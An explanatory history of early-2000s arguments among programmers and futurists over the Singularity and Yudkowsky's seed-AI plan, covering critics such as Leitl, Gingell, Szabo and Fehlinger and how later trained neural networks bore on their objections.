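# Doubts about the Singularity among programmers and engineers in the early 2000s, and how proponents answered

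## What were the Singularity and seed AI, and who argued about them?

The Singularity is a predicted point in history when smarter-than-human intelligence appears and change becomes extremely fast. Around 2000 the idea had a small, energetic following among futurists, science-fiction readers and programmers, who argued about it mostly online. A few of them meant to bring it about themselves by writing a program that could improve its own code. Many other programmers and engineers, some on the same mailing lists, thought this could not work, or at least that nobody had given a good reason to think it would.

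The oldest version of the argument comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is one of the things clever people do. A machine cleverer than any person would therefore design better machines than any person could, and those machines would design still better ones. He called this process an "intelligence explosion". Its end result is usually called superintelligence, an intelligence far above the best human minds in nearly every field. Good thought it more likely than not that the first machine cleverer than any person would arrive before 2000.

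Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist at San Diego State University, popularized the word "Singularity". In an essay for a NASA symposium in 1993, he wrote that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The name is an analogy with mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a place where a well-behaved model breaks down. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, stressed that a singularity only requires some regularity people had relied on to stop holding, and that nothing has to become infinite.

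Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for reading machines for the blind, reached a similar conclusion from graphs of the price and speed of computers across the twentieth century, in which he saw exponential growth. He called the general pattern accelerating returns, and argued that progress in information technology is exponential because each advance speeds the next. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045.

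These arguments are less compatible than their admirers tended to assume. Good's argument requires only one sufficiently clever machine, not a long-term trend. Kurzweil's curves show no break when human-level AI arrives, which is odd if its arrival sets off an intelligence explosion.

### One word, several claims

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, then at Berkeley, tried to get people to examine the idea properly. He wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the Singularity rarely stayed on any topic long enough to test it. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and 13 did. Good and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec were invited but were not among the 13. Vinge answered the comments, and for two weeks that September anyone could join in by email.

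Nick Bostrom, a young Swedish philosopher, made the most useful contribution by noticing that people were using "Singularity" for three different claims. "Verticality" was the claim that technology will at some point develop extremely fast. "Superintelligence" was the claim that someone will create superhuman intelligence. "Unpredictability" was the claim that past a certain point we can foresee next to nothing. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which ones belonged to the definition. It was unclear, for example, whether the arrival of superintelligence and very fast change would count as a Singularity if the future turned out to be fairly predictable. Bostrom granted that this was only a question about words, but thought it worth settling so that people would stop talking past each other.

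Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, set out the case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. But he rejected the idea that the world after superintelligence would be unpredictable. People would build the first superintelligence and could influence its values, and an observer who knew those values could predict a good deal about the world it went on to make. He was even willing to predict that it would colonise space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If nobody could know anything about the world afterwards, nobody would have any reason to try to steer towards a good one.

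Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, disputed the predicted speed of progress. He wrote that any singularity in an equation disappears once you add a "resistive term", and that real life always has one, such as a glitch or a power failure. Hanson accepted that new kinds of mind would probably appear within a century, including uploads, human minds copied into computers. He doubted that they would make progress explode or that we would find them incomprehensible. In *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) argued that the real disagreement was about timing. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that their descendants could achieve almost anything over a billion years. Vinge expected such advances within decades, with the world transformed a few years after that, and Hanson saw no analysis to support the shorter timescale.

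Pressed on this, Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that progress after it would be harder to understand than progress before. He treated everything else as scenarios. One was a hard takeoff, an intelligence explosion that runs its course in hours to months, too fast for society to react. Another was a soft takeoff over something like a century, which he said he hoped for. Hanson gave up, complaining that the concept now seemed to amount to "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

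Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most ardent of the thirteen, did not accept that the discussion should be about Vinge's definition. In Yudkowsky (1998), *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, he wrote that Vinge had noticed the Singularity rather than invented it, and that he himself was asking about "Earth's Singularity". Doubters who found a flaw in one version could therefore expect to hear that the real Singularity was a different one. A decade later, Sandberg (2009) was still reviewing rival definitions and models, from loose sketches to detailed models of economic growth.

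### Seed AI and the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky's plan for reaching the Singularity gave programmers something more definite to argue about. He was a self-taught American writer and programmer, twenty years old at the end of 1999, and he called his proposal "seed AI". Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: AI*, defined the term and claimed to have invented it. He was replying to Rob Harris, a list member who had dismissed talk of a seed AI turning on humanity as "Crap".

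A seed AI, in that definition, understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again. Yudkowsky expected this loop to continue until the program had either reached the limits of the available hardware or become intelligent enough to build nanotechnology, machinery that assembles things molecule by molecule. It could then presumably make its own hardware.

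Yudkowsky kept Good's loop but gave it a much lower starting point. Good began with a machine already cleverer than any human, whereas Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, described a seed that is "initially dumber than human". Programmers would only have to write something that understood programs well enough to improve itself, unaided, until it had general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and solve problems across many fields as people do. Yudkowsky thought code was the natural place to begin. Humans have a visual cortex but no "codic cortex", he wrote, so a human programmer is like a blind painter, and a machine with a built-in feel for code would have an advantage from the start. His best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had produced promising results in game-playing and chip design.

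All of this depends on the self-improvement loop continuing. It could instead stall at a bottleneck, a level at which each gain produces too small a further gain to keep the loop going.

Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He said these were deadlines, not forecasts. He feared that nanotechnological weapons might destroy humanity, and he wanted the AI to exist first. The work would begin with a freely shared, open-source design that volunteers and eventually a whole industry would extend, because he considered a mind "simply too complex to be developed by any one project". A non-profit would pay for the first prototype. He pictured the non-profit starting with one or two full-time developers and relying on grants and tax-deductible gifts until Silicon Valley millionaires took up the cause.

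By the following spring, Yudkowsky had grown more confident. In *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he announced a long document on how to build a seed AI and told the Extropians list that "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." The non-profit Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000 to build seed AI, with money from the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

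Yudkowsky then added a note that changed much of the plan. The institute no longer intended to work in the open, and the AI industry might be unnecessary. A private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and that it might take fewer resources than he had thought. His estimate of the work had shrunk from an industry to a small team because of a theory, not because anybody had a program that did part of the job, and this gave engineers who distrusted the project something specific to criticize. Within a year Yudkowsky also began to worry that a very intelligent machine would not automatically be kind, and the institute took up what it called Friendly AI, an AI designed to remain benevolent to humans as it improves itself.

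### Where the argument took place

Much of the debate happened on the Extropians mailing list, run by a movement that wanted to use technology to extend the limits of human life and intelligence. Its regulars in the late 1990s included Hanson, the cryptographic programmer Hal Finney and the philosopher Max More, who helped found the movement. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, refers to the "half-crazy Internet ecosystem" in which these ideas formed. That description fits the atmosphere, but the arguments were often better than the ones in print.

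Yudkowsky also ran a mailing list, SL4, for people who already took the Singularity seriously. The name stood for "shock level 4", the top of a scale he had devised for how strange a future a person could contemplate calmly. The list was the wrong place for a newcomer to ask whether any of this was possible, though critics of particular designs were welcome.

Outside the lists, the audience was larger and knew less of the background. Slashdot, a news site for programmers, let readers comment on each story, and working engineers came across the idea there without seeking it out. In 2000, Edge, a website for essays by scientists, published an attack on the idea by Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality. The same year, *Wired* magazine ran a long essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy wanted to halt some of the research because he feared that it would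 succeed, so he was not a doubter.

### What a doubter could reject

Someone who said "I don't believe in the Singularity" in 2000 could have meant several things. The most sweeping doubt was whether people could build human-level AI at all. Max More had no doubt that human-level AI would come at some point, but he doubted that it would run away to superintelligence. Others could accept that both would happen and still think that Yudkowsky's programme, a few people writing a seed AI in source code, would never produce either.

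Eugene Leitl belonged to that last group. He was a regular on the Extropians list and SL4, and one of the 34 people on Hanson's invitation list. He was among the fiercest critics of seed AI. He still expected a Singularity, but not from an AI that people had coded by hand.

These doubts are independent of one another. If somebody reached human-level AI by a quite different method, that would prove wrong the people who flatly denied it was possible, but it would not answer Leitl's complaint or settle More's question.

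Vinge, the man most associated with the Singularity, also took the doubts seriously. In September 1998 he ranked the outcomes he would bet on, while remarking that it was foolish to do so. His first choice was a very hard takeoff arising from finely distributed computing. His second matched the engineers' objection that there would be no Singularity, because programmers would never get beyond software engineering as we know it and complexity would defeat them.

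### How many engineers doubted it?

We can't tell from the archives how common a doubt was, because they preserve only the arguments of people who cared enough to write. Vinge noticed this effect himself. When he gave talks, the objection he heard most was that nobody could make a machine mind equal to a human one. That objection was almost absent among Hanson's thirteen commenters, who were enthusiasts. They most often objected to Vinge's claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

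The nearest thing to a head count comes from AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College in July 2006, fifty years after the summer project there that gave artificial intelligence its name. The audience answered multiple-choice questions live, with wireless voting devices. The organisers never published the results, but Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, obtained them and printed a selection. Two of the questions had the same answer options:

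| Earliest date | Machines simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | We understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 (5%) | 12 (11%) |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 (2%) | 15 (14%) |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 (11%) | 24 (22%) |
| More than 50 years | 50 (41%) | 44 (40%) |
| Never | 50 (41%) | 15 (14%) |
| Answers | 123 | 110 |

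The left-hand column seems to weigh heavily against the Singularity, because I. J. Good's intelligence explosion cannot start without full machine intelligence. Only 23 of 123 people expected machines to reach that level by 2056, and 50 said they never would.

The right-hand column is a reason for caution, though, because "never" drops to 14% there and nearly half the voters expected people to know enough to simulate human thought within fifty years. Different people may have answered each question, and knowing enough to build something is not the same as building it. But the size of the gap suggests that the phrase "every other aspect of human intelligence" put people off. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014) reports a suggestion by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, that some voters may have taken the question to be partly about consciousness. He also thought that many voters were probably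 students, which seems likely because the US defence research agency DARPA had paid for several dozen graduate and postdoctoral students to attend.

The veterans of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop also disagreed. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought human-level AI was likely but not assured by 2056. Oliver Selfridge thought it would not arrive by then, and Ray Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off.

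Other polls of the time gave different answers, which varied with who was asked. AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* describes a 2005 report by William Bainbridge, who asked 26 contributors to a series of reports on converging technologies when it would be possible to build machines functionally equivalent to the human brain. Their median answer was 2085. Two years later Bruce Klein, who worked with the Singularity Institute, ran an informal survey on greater-than-human AI. AI Impacts' *A summary of AI surveys* reports 888 responses with a median between 2030 and 2050, and lists the participants as "Futurism?".

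None of these polls sampled working programmers, and the published results do not separate doubt about building human-level AI from doubt about runaway self-improvement. Müller and Bostrom separated the two in a 2012–2013 survey of four groups, one of them drawn from the hundred most-cited authors in AI, of whom 29 replied. That group's median estimate was a 50% chance of machines able to do most human jobs by 2050. Asked to suppose that such machines existed, the same people gave a median chance of 5% that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and 50% within thirty. By then many leading researchers could imagine human-level AI, but very few of them expected a hard takeoff.

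## Could programmers design a general intelligence?

The most direct objection to seed AI was that a mind is too complicated for people to write. Even if a seed AI could later improve itself, people had to write the first version. Eugene Leitl argued on the Extropians list for years that no team would ever succeed.

### The complexity barrier

In September 1999 Leitl replied to Billy Brown, another list member, who had argued that AI would advance slowly if intelligence needs data structures too tangled for any human to follow. If fairly ordinary programming is enough, Brown reasoned, a machine could understand its own workings and would quickly surpass us. Brown thought the first case slightly more likely. Leitl had no doubts, and wrote that human-coded AI "will never become relevant". He held that people could set up the conditions in which a mind might develop, but could not write the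 mind itself.

Part of his reason was a low opinion of engineering. In a 1998 exchange with Yudkowsky, he had wondered why so many people, especially programmers, trusted brittle man-made systems when natural selection produces robust ones. He gave the example of a word-recognition circuit that an evolutionary program had designed in a way no human engineer would have. It used about a hundred cells of a reconfigurable chip, joined in a mesh of feedback loops, and exploited undocumented electrical quirks of the silicon.

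Yudkowsky admired evolved circuits. He compared human designs to Lego, bright, blocky and easy to break, and evolved designs to an arch of tightly packed wood splinters, stronger in every section but upside down. He blamed the fragility of software on programmers, who work slowly and can attend to only one thing at a time. In his view, a seed AI would have neither limitation. Even if he was right, that would not help the programmers who had to write the seed AI.

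The same gap appeared again two years later, when Yudkowsky was promoting the "Sysop", a superintelligence that would protect humanity and individual rights. Leitl (2000) replied in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin* with a long list of demands. He told Yudkowsky to explain how human programmers would get through the "complexity bareer" without using evolutionary algorithms, and wanted evidence that it could be done, or at least a theoretical argument.

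Yudkowsky answered the same day. "Evolution is the degenerate case of intelligent design in which intelligence equals zero," he wrote. He asked why a seed AI, if he happened to have one lying around, should test millions of unintelligent mutations when it could test millions of intelligent ones. But Leitl had asked how to build the first intelligent machine, and Yudkowsky was assuming it already existed. Matt Gingell, another regular in these threads, saw this problem at once. He wrote that evolution was interesting because it does not assume that you already have an intelligent machine "lying around".

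Samantha Atkins, who was sympathetic to the proposal, nevertheless asked whether Yudkowsky and "a company of master-hackers" really meant to program the AI's senses from scratch. She expected them to need evolutionary methods for much of the design and tuning.

By April 2001 Leitl was saying outright that an AI was "too complex to be written, period". When Aleks Jakulin remarked that AI had proved too complicated for a small team working for a year or two, Leitl answered that thousands of teams had failed at it over decades, and that perhaps there was a reason. This record of failure is weaker evidence than he made it sound. People had owned computers for only fifty years, as Gingell had pointed out the year before, and many flying machines crashed before anyone had an engine light enough for flight.

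### Breeding a mind instead

Leitl wanted to evolve an AI. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidate programs, changes them at random, keeps the ones that score best on some task, and repeats. Nobody has to understand how the resulting programs work. In May 2000 Leitl argued that evolution was the only general method known to work, since it had produced us. Evolution also gets around the complexity barrier, because the process that makes a mind can be far simpler than the mind.

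As a modest first step, Leitl proposed evolving the mutation functions themselves, which are small programs that alter other programs. A random change to machine code nearly always crashes the program, so evolution has little to select from. A good mutation function would make changes that usually leave the program working. These functions would run inside a simulated computer, where a crash does no harm, and the system would discard any that broke memory limits or ran too long.

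Gingell used an example to show that evolution goes faster when the encoding makes sensible changes easy. If an animal has a separate gene for the length of each leg, a mutation that lengthens one leg leaves it walking in circles. The same mutation in a single gene controlling both legs makes both longer, which might be useful.

Leitl admitted that evolved circuits did not yet scale up to complex tasks. Anders Sandberg, who had tried evolving mutation functions himself, told him in 2001 that it was a very hard problem. Sandberg thought evolutionary algorithms were great for specialised modules but lousy for anything ill-defined, and he had seen no evidence that computing power alone would produce smarter behaviour. Leitl replied that nobody had yet tried real evolution. He said researchers used toy populations and a fixed mutation rule, ran them for a few rounds, and then complained about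 the results. But he also conceded that "we must first learn to evolve", and that this might take several decades of hard work, so his case against hand design was much stronger than his case for evolution as a replacement.

Damien Sullivan, another list member, raised two further difficulties. First, no unaided human could design a Pentium processor, but people with design software do it routinely, so the limits of the unaided brain do not determine what a well-equipped team can build. Second, an evolved AI would be "a cryptic mess of intelligent code" and would find itself almost as hard to understand as we find our own brains, which is a problem if the Singularity is supposed to come from a machine rewriting itself. Leitl replied that there would be a large population of such AIs, all hacking themselves and the hardware they ran on.

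### Letting the machine learn

Gingell made a different proposal in May 2000, the day after Yudkowsky announced his long document on building a seed AI. Gingell thought the document required too much of a first program and that the right starting point was "a burbling infant". He proposed connecting a sufficiently powerful learning system to raw pixels and letting it work out for itself that there are objects, that they persist when out of sight, and that some events cause others. If anyone could build that, he wrote, self-improvement at the level of source code would be "a historical footnote".

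Dan Fabulich, who defended Yudkowsky's design throughout the thread, answered "No" and wrote that learning of this kind would need millions of years and plenty of trials. Gingell objected that a child touches a hot stove once or twice and then stops, without trying thousands of random strategies first. Fabulich replied that the child starts with an enormous amount of inherited knowledge. Babies a few months old are already surprised when an object vanishes. Evolution took millions of years to produce that knowledge, and programmers would have to put it into an AI by hand or wait for the AI to acquire it.

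They disagreed mainly about what a learning machine could use as a score. Fabulich granted that a machine might list many ways of dividing up its raw sense data, but he could not see how it would tell the good ones from the bad. He argued that our ancestors had a test, because bad ideas about the world stopped them from breeding, but that a machine would have none, however fast it ran. Gingell had guessed that a few months on a computer as powerful as a brain would be enough to learn that objects are permanent. Fabulich thought Gingell couldn't do it even with a machine a hundred million times faster.

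Gingell answered that a theory can be judged by how briefly it accounts for the data. He asked Fabulich to imagine a set of character strings that includes ab, aab, abb and aaabbb. The obvious description, "one or more a's followed by one or more b's", is short, covers every example and lets in little else. A learner could prefer descriptions like that without anybody marking its answers, which is the idea behind unsupervised learning. Gingell believed that some general algorithm for finding such descriptions existed. He could not produce it, and he admitted that he would be disappointed if minds turned out to be "junk spaghetti code".

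In *One Half an Argument*, his reply to Jaron Lanier on Edge, Ray Kurzweil also wrote that nobody would program human intelligence link by link, and that one huge evolutionary algorithm would not produce it either. He thought the brain's initial design was only moderately complex, and that its connections then organise themselves through experience.

### Yudkowsky's five layers

Despite their quarrels, Yudkowsky agreed with Leitl that a mind was enormously complicated. He blamed the failures of AI on researchers who had looked for one simple key to the mind, such as logic or parallel processing. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) told AI designers to assume that they were underestimating the task, "even after you take this rule into account".

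But Yudkowsky believed that human designers have an advantage over evolution because they can plan. Evolution keeps a part only if it is immediately useful. Suppose an eye needs five independent genes and a fifth of the population carries each one. Only one animal in 3,125 will have all five, so the genes have to become common one at a time, each because of some advantage of its own. A designer can add all five at once. Yudkowsky concluded that people could start with a complete but "imbecilic" mind and use whatever intelligence it had to help build the rest. Evolution, by contrast, accumulated complex special-purpose machinery for a very long time before it happened to produce general intelligence.

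His design had five layers, and each one used the layer below:

1. Code is ordinary programming.
2. Sensory modalities play the part of sight or hearing. They pick out features in incoming data, and they can also run in reverse to produce mental images.
3. Concepts are patterns that can recognise something in a sensory modality, or change an image there.
4. Thoughts are structures of concepts, a little like sentences.
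5. Deliberation is a train of thoughts, each of which alters the mental picture that the next one works on.

To show what the middle layers were for, Yudkowsky asked his readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a glass pyramid with smoothed edges in less than a second. His mind had taken the shape from "triangle" and ignored its colour and line width, turned the flat figure into a solid one, and rounded off the edges because sharp glass cuts people. A program that stores "triangular" and "light bulb" only as labels linked to other labels has no means of doing any of this.

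He thought the most damaging mistake in AI was to imitate high-level behaviour without building the levels underneath. He imagined researchers who didn't know how addition works trying to build an arithmetic program by typing in sums one at a time. Covering every pair of 32-bit numbers would take eighteen billion billion entries. The researchers would puzzle over the "common-sense" problem for addition and launch internet projects to type in the missing sums, while hopeful futurists would blame earlier failures on slow computers. The satire is a fair diagnosis of AI projects that tried to store common sense as a very long list of statements.

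### A sense for code

The most unusual part of the plan was the "codic cortex", a sensory modality for perceiving program code. Hal Finney wrote that he had never understood it. It reminded him of the "watchmakers" in a science-fiction novel by Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle, animals that improve any machine by instinct. They fix a coffee maker to make perfect coffee, although they have never tasted it. Finney found them utterly implausible, because you can't improve a device without knowing what it is for. He asked whether the codic cortex would be any more than an optimising compiler, the standard tool that turns source code into faster machine code.

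Yudkowsky (2000), in *What is a codic cortex?*, replied that a codic cortex would see code rather than write it. A human reading a program that plays tic-tac-toe goes line by line and soon loses track. The AI would take in the whole program at once, up to the limits of its working memory, and a missing safety check would stand out to it as an edge stands out to the eye. He suggested that one way to do this was to run every line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, building up a picture of what the line does. Higher layers would handle the knowledge that the program plays tic-tac-toe.

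Yudkowsky conceded Finney's main point that improving a program requires understanding its purpose, and that the codic cortex would not supply this understanding. Brown tried to make the idea more practical by describing tools that programmers could add one at a time, including a library of code generators and, as a concession to Leitl, an elaborate system for evolving software components. But Brown started with an AI that already wrote code the way a human programmer does.

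Fabulich, the design's most loyal defender, said Yudkowsky had, if anything, found the many hard things that somebody would have to do, rather than the one simple trick that AI visionaries usually announce. Fabulich sometimes wondered if the idea was just that "once we hand code an AI, transhuman AI will be the easy part".

### One thought, then a mind

In August 2001, *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky 2001) set out what the programmers would do first. GISAI stands for "General Intelligence and Seed AI", the successor to Yudkowsky's 2000 document. The first milestone was to get each part to work in isolation. The second was to get all the parts to produce a single thought together, which he called a "choreographed" thought. The team would choose the thought and its symbols in advance, then debug the machinery until it produced that thought. They could not write special code for that one case,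 because the machinery had to be general, even if at first it could manage only one thought.

After that, the work would divide into three tracks. On the symbol track, programmers would write a symbol for "three billiard balls" by hand, and later one for "number". Then they would delete "three" and see if the AI could form it again in a simple simulated world where the idea was obviously useful. On the thought track, the AI would move from a few fixed structures with blanks in them to thoughts as free as grammatical sentences. On the deliberation track, it would move from one prearranged trigger for a thought to real sequences of thoughts. Self-improving rules in the style of Lenat's Eurisko would run in the background.

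Yudkowsky guessed that an AI partway along these tracks could learn tic-tac-toe. He expected that forming the concept of "number" would be extremely difficult. He also said he had left out memory, the senses and "whole bunches of stuff", including several things that had to happen before the first two milestones.

The plan was more concrete than his critics usually acknowledged, and an engineer could have started on it. But it describes what success would look like at each milestone without explaining how to get from one to the next, which was what Leitl had asked about. At one milestone, the programmers have arranged the larger structures of thought in advance, and at the next, such structures "are no longer necessary".

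Six months later Yudkowsky guessed that 80% of the work of building a seed AI would be building general intelligence, 10% making it improve itself and 10% making it Friendly. Self-improvement was the new idea in seed AI, and it was supposed to let a small group succeed where a whole field had failed. But by his estimate, most of the work was still the problem that AI researchers had been stuck on since the 1950s.

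The layered theory answered part of the objection by explaining why many earlier programs had been so shallow and naming the parts that a better one would need. But much of it is a specification. Yudkowsky listed three things that a working account of concepts would have to supply, including a way to form new concepts from experience with a realistic amount of computing. He added that the difficulties of meeting all three requirements at once seemed to multiply. In *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, he introduced the paper as the institute's "shot at the problem", which seems about right.

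He later wrote on his website that everything he had written up to 2002 was completely obsolete. He singled out the layered theory as no longer useful for building an AI from scratch, though still a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved. He seems to have written this before the paper was published as a book chapter in 2007.

The institute had meanwhile moved on to a successor theory. The researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed Yudkowsky's forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He quotes Yudkowsky as expecting the new theory to let the project manage with fewer people, provided they were brilliant. Garfinkel saw little clear use for any of this work in later AI, but admitted that he had not read the papers properly.

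### Is there a general intelligence to design?

Some doubters thought the problem was more fundamental than the amount of work involved. A few based their arguments on brain science. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for the idea of smart contracts, based his on economics. He did not publish his argument until 2011, but it is the clearest statement of a view that many engineers held.

Szabo observed that modern economies run on extreme specialisation, and that computers have likewise taken over mental work one task at a time, starting with arithmetic, then logic, accounting and typesetting. Each task had its own burst of exponential growth, but "intelligence in general" never had one. Around 1900, mental arithmetic was a leading sign of intelligence, whereas now a machine does quadrillions of sums and nobody cares. He expected AI to remain a collection of specialised systems, each brilliant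 at its own task and incapable of others. If somebody did build a general intelligence, specialised machines would easily outcompete it in the marketplace.

Szabo had also worked with evolutionary algorithms, and his view of them weakened Leitl's case. He argued that they can learn only from what can be simulated. John Koza, the leading figure in evolving programs, had produced about twenty useful inventions in about twenty years, and most were electronic circuits, which are easy to simulate. Szabo thought other kinds of machine learning had much the same limit.

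His readers objected that a machine that could do whatever an average person can do at a computer would transform the economy, whether or not anyone called it general. Their argument seems stronger to me.

Somebody has to build a specialised machine for each job, and an office is full of small, changing jobs that nobody would build one for.

In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky also replied to the idea that a mind is just a bundle of skills. He agreed that intelligence has many specialised parts, but argued that most of them specialise in serving the other parts. The heart, for example, helps an animal hunt by supplying oxygen to the rest of its body, and without a heart the animal could not hunt at all. Memory and mental imagery similarly serve almost any task, so a brain full of specialised parts can still be general-purpose.

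### What worked in the end

The companies that build today's leading systems train them rather than write them by hand in Yudkowsky's sense. Their engineers write a program that sets up a neural network, a mass of adjustable numbers, and then train it on huge amounts of text and other data. The network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and the training program adjusts each number so that the prediction would have been slightly better. Further training rewards the network for completing tasks. By late 2026, systems made this way were solving famous open problems in mathematics.

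Leitl's 2001 view has held up well. He wanted people to define the goals and then "let the system figure out the pattern of these little integers", which is close to a description of training. He was wrong about the mechanism, because training does not usually breed a population by random mutation. He also imagined a chess player emerging from a population of neural networks that played one another, and said the hardware for it did not exist. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, but its makers trained a network on the results rather than breeding it.

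Yudkowsky was therefore right that blind mutation is a wasteful way to search, but wrong to think that the only alternative was an intelligent designer. The training program does not understand minds, but it can calculate which way to adjust each number, and that turned out to be enough. His defenders point out that he has long called trained and evolved minds dangerous, not impossible. In the September 2000 exchange, though, his objection was that blind mutation is wasteful.

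Gingell came closest. Prediction gives a learning machine the score that Fabulich said it could never have. Fabulich was partly right, since language models learn a great deal of human knowledge from text that people wrote, but programmers do not have to type that knowledge in as rules. The same training taught the models to read and write programs without a codic cortex. They learned what code is for, as Finney required, from code and from people's explanations of it.

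Szabo's forecast has done worse. General systems have succeeded in the marketplace, and a single system can now write software, explain a contract and prove a theorem. Specialisation has not disappeared, since such a system may use a specialised program to check a calculation or a proof.

None of this proves that a team could never write a mind by hand, but nobody managed it before another method produced machines with general ability. The engineers who doubted Yudkowsky's method were right, but their doubts applied to only one way of making such machines and didn't show that general ability was impossible. Leitl thought a grown AI was entirely possible, and in April 2001 he advised against building one because "We would all die."

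## Does a mind need a body and a life rather than source code?

Leitl thought that the source code of a mind would be too complicated for people to write. In April 2001 Jim Fehlinger, another member of the Extropians list, suggested that a mind might not have source code at all. Fehlinger, who called himself an amateur and a dilettante, had grown bored with the broken promises of AI. Neuroscience revived his interest, especially the books of Gerald Edelman, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on antibodies before he turned to the brain. In *Contextualizing seed-AI proposals*, Fehlinger (2001) asked whether anyone on the list still believed that an AI could operate in a purely linguistic domain.

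### Words as directions to a place in memory

The well-known AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s, including Lenat's Eurisko, took in and put out strings of symbols. Their designers assumed they could produce intelligence by writing knowledge down as statements and linking them with logic. Edelman called this assumption cognitivism and thought it an intellectual swindle. Fehlinger called the alternative the "post-cognitivist" view, for want of a better term.

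On that view, language is a kind of shorthand that works because the speaker and the listener have similar bodies and brains and share many experiences. Fehlinger took much of this from *Going Inside*, a book by the science writer John McCrone, which quotes the neurobiologist Walter Freeman: "Consciousness is about bringing your entire history to bear on your next step". McCrone described a word as a puff of air that takes the listener's mind to a particular spot in its own memories. A sentence would then be no use to a listener without the relevant memories.

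Edelman and his colleague Giulio Tononi had tried to make the idea precise with mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another. It can be measured between a stimulus and a brain, or between parts of the same brain. They pointed out that a stimulus can share very little information with the brain and still greatly change how much information the brain's parts share with each other. They called the resulting change in the brain's complexity "complexity matching". In their example, a Chinese character sends the same pattern of light to the eyes of someone who reads Chinese and someone who reads only English, but it means something only to the first. The difference must come from how experience has already changed the two brains.

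Fehlinger concluded that both the world and the brain are "denser" than any network of sentences. He compared the things we have words for to raisins in a muffin. The muffin has many more points than raisins, and only the muffin holds the raisins in position. He had felt this most painfully when love affairs went wrong and no amount of talking helped. In his view, an AI made of linked sentences was all raisins. The final effort at that approach was Cyc, Lenat's long-running project to give a computer common sense by entering facts and rules in a formal language, and Fehlinger had heard little encouraging news of it.

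### Two theories in one document

Fehlinger's real target was *Coding a Transhuman AI*, the design document Yudkowsky had announced the year before and since revised. He could not tell which side it supported, so he copied out passages and sorted them.

He counted as cognitivist the passages about an AI that rewrites its own source code and perceives programs through a codic cortex, and also Yudkowsky's opinion of neural networks. Yudkowsky was suspicious of anybody who wanted to solve a problem with one, and would think, "If you really understood the problem, you wouldn't be using neural nets."

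The list of post-cognitivist passages was at least as long. It included Yudkowsky's attacks on programs that represent a light bulb only as a label. He wrote that nobody is born with experience of butterflies, only with a visual cortex that makes it possible to see and remember them. He warned that even a perfect copy of a human brain's inherited functions might do nothing but burble for its first year. Although he planned to write a mind in code, he had also laid down a "Law of Pragmatism", by which any form of thought that mathematicians can formalise is too simple to contribute much to intelligence.

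Yudkowsky complained that neural networks are very hard to understand, debug or modify, and said he believed in "mindstuff that both human programmers and the AI can understand and manipulate". Fehlinger suggested that any code a person can sit down and write is too high-level to be the stuff of a mind.

The sorting was a little unfair, because a readable program can learn things nobody can read. But Yudkowsky needed more than that, because his AI was supposed to inspect its own concepts and redesign them.

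Fehlinger thought the document was confused because Yudkowsky had noticed that the old symbolic approach was in trouble but could not let go of it. Without source code, the AI would have nothing to improve, and without self-improvement there would be no Singularity, which Yudkowsky expected to save the human race. Yudkowsky compared his AI with a human researcher who could read his own "neural source code", and Fehlinger asked in brackets what would follow if there was no such thing. Speculating about an opponent's motives is unfair, but this question does not depend on Yudkowsky's motives.

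### "The answer is a resounding 'No'"

Yudkowsky replied that he must be a "post-post-cognitivist". On first reading the post, he had taken it for the old debate about symbols, which he was glad to be out of. In his layered design, concepts rest on sensory modalities, and he argued that classical AI had failed because it had the structure of thoughts but no concepts to fill it. He gave the example of a "green hotdog". The word "hotdog" calls up an image, "green" changes it, and the resulting picture, spread across the visual cortex, holds most of the meaning. An AI would need some equivalent workspace to construct a thought. He emphatically answered "No" to whether his design was symbolic or connectionist (based on neural networks), calling the choice one of the false dichotomies that had crippled the field.

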